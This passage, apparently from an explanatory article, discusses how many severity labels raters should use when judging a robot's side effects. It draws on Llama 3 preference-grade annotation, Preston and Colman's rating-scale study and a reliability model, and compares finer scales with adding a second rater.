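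The example shows the best case, in which people use only the two levels nearest the truth. An annotator who ignores the middle options and still answers 0 or 1 also satisfies the assumption, but then the longer scale gains nothing. With severity labels, unlike shares of a population, being right on average has no clear meaning until someone decides what number a label like "mild" stands for. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the answer. Robot designers could similarly tell raters that "mild" means a side effect worth up to five extra moves to avoid.

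Finer labels also help only if later steps use the extra detail. For the language model Llama 3, Meta's team collected four grades of preference, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". According to Liu and colleagues, training then treated the top two grades as the same and discarded examples with the other two, so the annotators' effort on those distinctions was largely wasted. A severity label is likewise wasted if the planner gives every rejected action the same penalty.

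### How many labels can a rater use?

Psychologists have studied scale length for much longer than roboticists. In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, Preston and Colman (2000) asked 149 people to rate a shop or restaurant they had recently visited, using scales with 2 to 11 points and one with 101. Scales with two, three or four points did relatively poorly on several measures of reliability, validity and ability to distinguish between ratings. Results improved up to about seven points. On scales with more than ten points, people's answers tended to be less consistent when they repeated the ratings. Respondents liked the ten-point scale best, closely followed by the seven-point and nine-point scales. The best number of points for rating damage could be different, because people rating a restaurant are usually describing a mild opinion about a familiar experience.

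A simple model shows why the benefit of a finer scale levels off. Suppose the harm of different effects follows a normal distribution, and a rater perceives each effect's harm with random error. The *reliability* is the correlation between two such perceptions of the same effect. Dividing perceived harm into classes loses detail, but with well-placed thresholds the loss shrinks quickly as the number of classes grows. The table shows how much of the variation in true harm a single rating explains.

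| Classes | Reliability 0.5 | Reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 51% |
| 3 | 40% | 65% |
| 5 | 46% | 74% |
| 7 | 48% | 76% |
| 10 | 49% | 78% |
| unlimited | 50% | 80% |

Going from two classes to three is a substantial improvement that would take a 21% drop in reliability to cancel. Going from five to seven is a small improvement that a 4% drop would cancel, for instance from 0.50 to 0.48, so the longer scale is worse if the extra labels make raters even slightly more careless or confused.

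A designer could use the extra effort to get a second opinion instead. If two equally strict raters with a reliability of 0.5 each use three classes and make independent errors, their average explains about 57% of the variation, which is more than either rater could explain alone on any scale. With a reliability of 0.8, two three-class ratings explain about 77%, roughly the same as a single rating with seven or ten classes. A second rater has to watch the whole clip, whereas a few more labels add only a moment's thought. A second rater is therefore the better choice when raters are inconsistent, but when they are consistent, a longer scale gives a similar improvement for less effort.
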